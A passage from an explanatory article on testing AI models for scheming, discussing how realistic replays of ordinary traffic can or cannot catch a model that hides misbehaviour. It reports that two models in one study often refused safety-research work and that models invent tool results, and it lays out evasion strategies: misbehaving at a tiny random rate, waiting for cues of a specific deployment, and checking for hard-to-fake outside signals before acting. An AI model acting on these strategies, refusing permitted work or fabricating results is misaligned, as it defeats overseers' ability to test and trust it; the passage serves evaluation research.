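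Another strategy is to misbehave at random. In the essay's example, a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving. But in 200,000 replayed conversations, the same model would misbehave about 20 times on average. To have a 90% chance of never misbehaving in the replay, it would have to lower its rate to about one in 1.9 million, which would still mean over 500 cases per billion replies after release.

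Schoen objected in the comments that dividing the problem into kinds of awareness could give developers false confidence. Instead of checking whether it is in deployment, a model might check whether it could get away with enough to achieve a particular goal. In Schoen's example, a model has learned that a copy of o3 runs at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, and waits for signs that it is running there too. Showing that the model can't generally tell tests from deployment wouldn't rule this out. The essay's author accepted that nobody can be sure in advance which strategies a scheming model would use.

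### Stakes and opportunity

The best argument for realism is that it removes an easy cue that the model is being tested, so replaying ordinary requests would expose a model that behaves well only in obvious tests. Most everyday failures also occur in ordinary requests, including invented tool results, which a model can produce without any hidden plan. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game their evaluations. For such models, they found that longer audits with several attempts drew out more misbehaviour than critique refinement did, even though the audits were less realistic.

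The argument is weaker for a model that responds to stakes or opportunity, because ordinary traffic rarely contains a chance to do serious harm. Souly and colleagues created such chances in their safety-research scenarios and found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, though two often refused the work. But they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught.

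It is difficult to add an opportunity to a real session without making it look planted. In some of the continuation audits about a colleague's login, the model never ran a command that would have revealed the login. The auditor's instructions were to observe rather than push, which kept the sessions natural but left nothing to test in those runs. The low rate of 1–6% therefore partly reflects missing opportunities, and a developer should count how many runs contained an opportunity before concluding that a model is trustworthy.

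Some opportunities can't be safely reproduced in a test. A tester can fake a confirmation that a payment went through, but can't safely let an untrusted model move large sums of real money. A model with access to the outside world could look for effects that are hard to fake, such as a message appearing on a public blockchain, and wait until it finds them before taking such an opportunity.
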